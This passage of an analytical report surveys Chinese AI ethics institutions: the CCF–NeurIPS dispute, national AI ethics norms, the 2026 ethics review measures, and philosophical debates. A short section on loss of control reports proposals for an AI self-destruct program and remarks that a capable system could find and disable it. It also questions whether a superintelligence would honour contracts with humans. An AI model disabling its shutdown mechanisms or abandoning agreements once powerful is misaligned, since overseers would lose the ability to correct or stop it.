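The protests probably still mattered. NeurIPS thanked the community for drawing its attention to the problem, and a conference with so many Chinese authors and reviewers could hardly ignore a boycott. CCF was the first of the two large Chinese bodies to act, but the reversal came soon after CAST's statement and while reviewers abroad were also withdrawing, so no one can say how much of it was due to CCF. Most likely, the foundation made a real mistake and corrected it faster because the objections were so damaging.

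### What happened to the threat

NeurIPS appears to have kept its class A rating. Two copies of CCF's ratings, *CCF评级AI方向整理* and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, list it in class A, but CCF published neither. *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)* (NeverGpDzy, 2026) dates the list's seventh edition to March 2026, so the copies may reflect a decision that CCF made before the dispute. But CCF had made removal conditional, and NeurIPS changed its policy within two days of the threat.

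The call to boycott had no such condition or end date, and it is unclear whether CCF formally withdrew it. CAST kept its measures in place after the apology. In April a former NeurIPS area chair, one of the scientists who oversee reviewing, told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" at home and hurt their careers. By then the pressure fell mostly on Chinese researchers, who had not written the policy and whose papers NeurIPS was willing to consider.

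People from Chinese institutions are still taking part in the conference, which is due to open in Sydney on 6 December 2026. Liu Tieyan of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy is among the invited speakers. He is the first serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), on the Chinese portal NetEase. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

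Chinese institutions have meanwhile been building alternatives. One is WAICA, the conference whose papers employers agreed to treat like class A work. It held its first meeting in Shanghai in July, and CCF's president, Sun Ninghui, was due to speak. It accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions. WAICA is still much smaller than the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which received more than 4,000 submissions from China alone in 2026.

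IJCAI is also the best available test of how much CCF's ratings influence researchers, because CCF had recently moved it from class A to class B. Chinese authors still supplied over 60 per cent of its submissions, and Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate the effect of the ratings. The evidence for this is limited. Leiphone gives no figure for Chinese submissions in earlier years, and IJCAI usually closes submissions in January, so many authors may have submitted before the new list came out. The 2027 figures will be a better guide, since authors will know about the lower rating before they submit.

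## How the committees relate to state rules and to Chinese debates on AI

On 17 June 2019, three weeks after the CAAI committee's launch, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee published national principles for AI. The office in charge of carrying out the 2017 AI plan had set up this state-appointed expert group. That same month, Chen Xiaoping was still telling reporters how he thought guidelines should be organised.

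The Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (2019) set out eight principles for everyone involved in AI to follow: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Agile governance means dealing with risks promptly as the technology develops and continuing to study the dangers of more advanced AI. The expert group collected suggestions online, held repeated discussions and consulted widely, but did not name any learned society or individual in its account of the drafting. Someone from CAAI or CCF may have sent in comments, but there is no evidence that anyone did. The call for harmony between people and machines resembles Chen's mission for AI ethics, but "harmony" is so common in Chinese official writing that the resemblance is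 not evidence of his influence.

The same expert group issued the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. They contain six basic requirements (human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability and ethical education) and 18 specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. Some are fairly concrete, such as the rules that people may refuse an AI service, stop interacting with it at any time or shut the system down, and that humans always bear the final responsibility. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Norms don't specify any punishments or means of enforcement. The Norms also don't mention CAAI or CCF.

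The Norms carry no penalties, but they later gained some practical force. In December 2024 Chongqing's science bureau issued a guide to research ethics review that cites the Norms as one of its bases and covers the same four kinds of AI activity. CAAI's committee published no guidelines, but if it had, a local review guide could have cited them too.

### The ethics review measures

China had general rules on ethics review before it wrote separate ones for AI. Under the 2023 general measures, an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics review committee if its research touches an ethically sensitive field. The AI measures build on these rules. The government published a draft for comment in August 2025, and the final trial version, dated 20 March 2026, became public in April. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports that the Ministry of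 Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued the final version.

The final text lays out a procedure. The head of an AI project submits a plan describing the algorithms, the data, the tests and the intended users, together with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and between them they must know about AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They consider six aspects:

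- human well-being
- fairness
- controllability and trustworthiness
- transparency
- traceable responsibility
- privacy

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. After approval, the committee usually checks the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

Riskier projects on a government list also need a second review by outside experts and a check at least every six months. According to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*, the extra scrutiny applies to systems that influence human behaviour, affect public opinion, or operate with a high degree of automation where safety is at stake. The measures create no fines of their own, and authorities punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal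 information and scientific progress.

The closest documented link between these rules and the two societies is CAST, which supervises CCF. CAST was one of the ten bodies that jointly issued the 2023 measures, alongside several ministries and the science committee of the Central Military Commission. It was also among the eleven issuers of the 2025 draft, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final version had ten issuers, and it is unclear whether CAST was one of them. No record shows either society, or Chen Xiaoping, Wang Guoyu or Chen Daoxu, taking part in the drafting, though CAST could easily have asked CCF or CAAI for advice.

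Between the two versions, privacy became a separate subject of review, human well-being moved to the top, and respect for intellectual property disappeared from the list of principles. No evidence links these changes to either society.

The final measures encourage learned societies to help write and test ethics standards, including group standards, and to do research, train specialists and educate the public. Article 34 allows a society to write detailed norms and guidelines on AI ethics review for its own field.

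Officials may need this help, since Yao lists incomplete standards and a shortage of professional tools among companies' problems. In May the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that already had national AI industry zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists turning review experience into technical standards and compiling training materials among the programme's tasks. It also names emotional dependence as a growing risk, a concern similar to the one in Chen's earlier question about people who don't care whether a robot's feelings are real.

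### Committees that approve and committees that advise

In English, "ethics committee" refers both to the bodies that these measures require and to those of CAAI and CCF, but they do very different jobs. If a hospital wanted to develop a model that decides which patients a doctor sees first, its own review committee could ask whether the model underestimates pain in women, demand more tests, refuse permission, or halt the project a year later. CCF's ethics committee couldn't insist on seeing the data, but it could write a guide to such models, which the hospital's committee might use or ignore.

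The measures do not require learned societies to set up review committees. A society might still get closer to decisions by hosting an ethics service centre, which reviews projects for organisations that have no suitable committee. Local governments and ministries can base these centres at existing institutions, and the measures don't exclude societies. A centre may not carry out both the first and the second review of the same project.

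A weakness of in-house review is that the reviewers work for an organisation that wants its projects to go ahead. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2025), of Beihang University, argues that ethics review in China is often a formality or exists only on paper. Zhao traces this to confusion about what review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. In Zhao's account, reviewers use non-compulsory social norms to judge whether a project is reasonable, so nobody should expect review to work like a licensing system.

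Zhao would separate general ethics committees from ethics *review* committees and make review committees compulsory only for sensitive research. Officials would then use the review results, together with security risk assessments, to decide on further controls. This would probably reduce empty paperwork, but it relies on people recognising a sensitive project early. That is difficult with a general-purpose model, which may start as ordinary research and later be used in a hospital.

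Zhao was writing before the AI measures appeared. The measures address part of the complaint by setting deadlines, giving reviewers specific questions to ask, and requiring organisations to protect the independence of their committees. However, a committee can meet every deadline and still approve whatever its employer wants. A learned society could help, since its experts needn't work for the applicant. It could train reviewers or publish examples of projects that a committee ought to refuse. Neither CAAI nor CCF is known to have done either.

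### A policy community led by officials

The societies may have had influence even without a named role in drafting. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice*, a 2022 study, offers a way to think about less visible influence. It applies the concept of a "community of practice", a group of people who develop common ideas by working on the same problems, to Chinese policymaking. The study examines how the members learn together and how that changes China's ethical concerns about AI. It finds a fairly stable group of officials, academics and people from companies, which the government actively cultivates and leads.

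This scheme has no separate category for learned societies. CAAI and CCF would fall somewhere between the academics and the companies, with CAST connecting them to the state. Chen's original plan fits the scheme well, because he meant to consult researchers and industry and then give policymakers a draft. Wang Guoyu fits it even better, since she advised Shanghai's AI zone while co-chairing the CCF committee. She may have had influence through Shanghai that her CCF post didn't give her. But almost anyone prominent in Chinese AI ethics could belong to such a community, and we can't tell from membership whose suggestion ended up in a rule.

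### Wang Guoyu on general-purpose models

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Wang published an article on general-purpose models with two researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It is the best evidence of how a leader of the CCF committee thinks about modern AI. Her author's note mentions her CCF post, but the article is not a CCF statement. The laboratory, which develops models itself, helped fund the article.

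Teng, Wang and Wang start from two features of these models. Emergence means that models develop abilities during training that nobody designed, so developers can't be sure what a model will do. Homogeneity means that many products depend on similar designs or on the same model, so a single flaw can spread to all of them. One of their examples is an OpenAI vision model that classified a green apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod, with 99.7 per cent confidence. The same kind of mistake could matter a great deal in medical diagnosis or a criminal investigation.

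The article compares a model to a mirror that reflects its training data and not the world. If the data mostly describe a group of people in hostile terms, the model is likely to do so too. Developers try to correct this by filtering the data or by training the model further on selected examples, but the article shows that the available tools were crude. A widely used filter for abusive language gave a comment a score of 0.6 if six out of ten raters found it offensive. Because the score didn't measure how bad the comment was, a mild insult that every rater recognised could score higher than a serious threat that half of them missed.

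They also worry about who makes the ethical decisions. OpenAI reviewed every proposed use of an early version of GPT-3, which probably prevented some harm but left one company judging what everyone else could build. The article recommends ethics committees with members from several disciplines, transparent rules and third-party review, but it doesn't propose a role for CCF in these arrangements. The recommendations go further than the in-house committees of the 2026 measures, which require outside review only for listed projects.

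Their list of dangers covers unreliability, bias, privacy and energy use. It is a good account of what could go wrong with a model that people use as a tool, but it includes little about the risks of a model that pursues its own goals.

### Philosophers on AI as a subject

Chinese philosophers had meanwhile been debating whether AI could be a subject, meaning something with its own will and point of view. Hou describes several positions. Duan Weiwen thinks present systems only imitate what a subject does, and calls them "quasi-subjects". Liu Yong'an thinks they can't be moral agents because they lack consciousness. Dai Yibin agrees that they aren't moral agents, but thinks some, such as a robot that has learned language and looks after an old person, could still deserve moral consideration.

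Neither committee needed to settle this debate, because Chen asked how people actually treat robots and CCF's rules govern human conduct. But the debate has practical consequences for responsibility. Duan concludes that society should distinguish the responsibility of whoever controls a system from that of whoever designed it, and a CCF code for AI developers would have had to make the same distinction.

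The dispute over Confucian robot ethics comes closer to providing a rule for hard choices, which Chen's theory lacked. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed building robots around three Confucian virtues. Loyalty comes first, and requires a robot to carry out its assigned role. Reciprocity requires it not to do to people what they would most dislike if it has another option. Humaneness requires it to help people improve morally, and to refuse to help them do wrong, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two.

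Liu tested these rules on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A robot driving the tram would divert it, because that is part of the driver's job. A robot bystander would do nothing, and no robot would push a man off a bridge to stop the tram. Many people would accept these answers. By the same reasoning, a self-driving car should protect its passengers rather than sacrifice them to save a larger number of pedestrians.

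Two Chinese critics objected to the proposal in 2020. Wu Tongli argued that Liu had turned virtues that depend on context into a set of rules, and that the tram cases leave out too much of real life. Fang Xudong argued that putting a robot's assigned role first could make it morally indifferent. In a passage of the *Mencius*, anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion, whatever their role.

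I think Fang's objection is the stronger one. For example, a care-home robot whose only role is to deliver medicine might roll past a man lying on the floor. Its designers could add "help anyone who has fallen" to the role, but they would have to foresee every such emergency.

### Loss of control and superintelligence

Some philosophers took the idea of AI escaping human control seriously at a time when Chen considered it remote. Hou reports that Zhao Tingyang warned in 2018 of a system able to invent its own language and reflect on its whole design, and proposed giving AI a self-destruct program. Such a program seems unlikely to work, since a system that understood its whole design could presumably find and disable it. Wang Tian'en argued in 2020 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He also doubted that building human values into AI would be easy, because people disagree about values.

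For a while, a view much like Chen's had support close to the state. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Official attention has since grown. By September 2026 the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. In May, Concordia AI's monitoring had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

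Some of this has reached the people who write technical standards. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, produced a report on AI agents. It deals mostly with immediate problems such as data leaks and tools used without permission, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. For agents, these standards could do some of what Chen wanted from the lowest level of his system, the codes for particular applications.

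Philosophers have also begun writing about superintelligence. In June 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* that AI ethics is turning into law, institutions and engineering, but that even this will not be enough for systems far more capable than people. They proposed "intelligent contracts" between humans and AI, in which software would detect ethical conflicts, suspend them and pass them to people to decide.

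The argument is weakest on why a superintelligence would keep its side of the contract. The authors acknowledge that a state may abandon an agreement it made out of necessity once it becomes powerful enough. They hope that a contract on a more positive basis would avoid this, but they would need to show that a much stronger party had a lasting reason to accept it.

Wang Guoyu directs one of the two Fudan University centres behind the report. She is not listed among the report's writers or advisers, so it is not evidence that she has changed her mind since 2022.

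### Prepared the ground, or bypassed?

The newer bodies that deal with these risks have closer links to government than either society's ethics committee. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey for Concordia AI, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) named two associations as major players. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee, had announced a working group on ethics, and its safety committee had published a benchmark for testing models. The Cyber Security Association of China answers to the internet regulator and had an expert committee on AI safety. The survey mentions neither CAAI nor CCF.

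That omission may partly reflect the survey's focus on severe risks from the most advanced models, which would naturally exclude plagiarism rules and care robots. Concordia AI also advises the Alliance's safety committee and knows its work unusually well. It published a new edition of the survey in July 2026, and its newsletter that year covered much the same kind of institution. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260 had set up a working group for AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institution had extended its benchmark to the most severe risks. Neither society appears in the newsletter's headlines from May to October 2026, though headlines are only a rough guide to an institution's importance.

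Another newcomer is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and State Council adviser Xue Lan. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

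That was also when CAAI appointed Chen, so the two societies arguably prepared the ground by bringing engineers and philosophers together before the subject was popular. Duan Weiwen and Cao Jianfeng, who both spoke at Chen's 2021 forum, were expert advisers on the Fudan report five years later. Officials also seem to consider learned societies useful. A 2024 Beijing draft called for making better use of them in guiding researchers to follow ethical rules. Still, Chen worried mainly about products and business models, which makes him an unlikely forerunner of an association concerned with catastrophic risk.

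There is firmer evidence that others bypassed the committees. In 2019 alone, Hou records AI ethics documents from a national standards group in April, the state's expert committee in June, Tencent in July and a Shanghai youth committee for computing in August. The Shanghai group responded to the national principles with its own declaration in about ten weeks. Officials then relied on their expert committee for the 2021 Ethical Norms and on ministries for the review measures, while institutions with engineers and laboratories took on safety testing. This reading explains much better who wrote the rules. The societies may well have helped to train people and spread ideas, but the evidence for that is mostly timing and familiar names.

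CAAI and CCF were bypassed in the drafting, but Article 34, in force since March 2026, allows either society to write a guide to AI ethics review for its own field. No such guide has been found so far.
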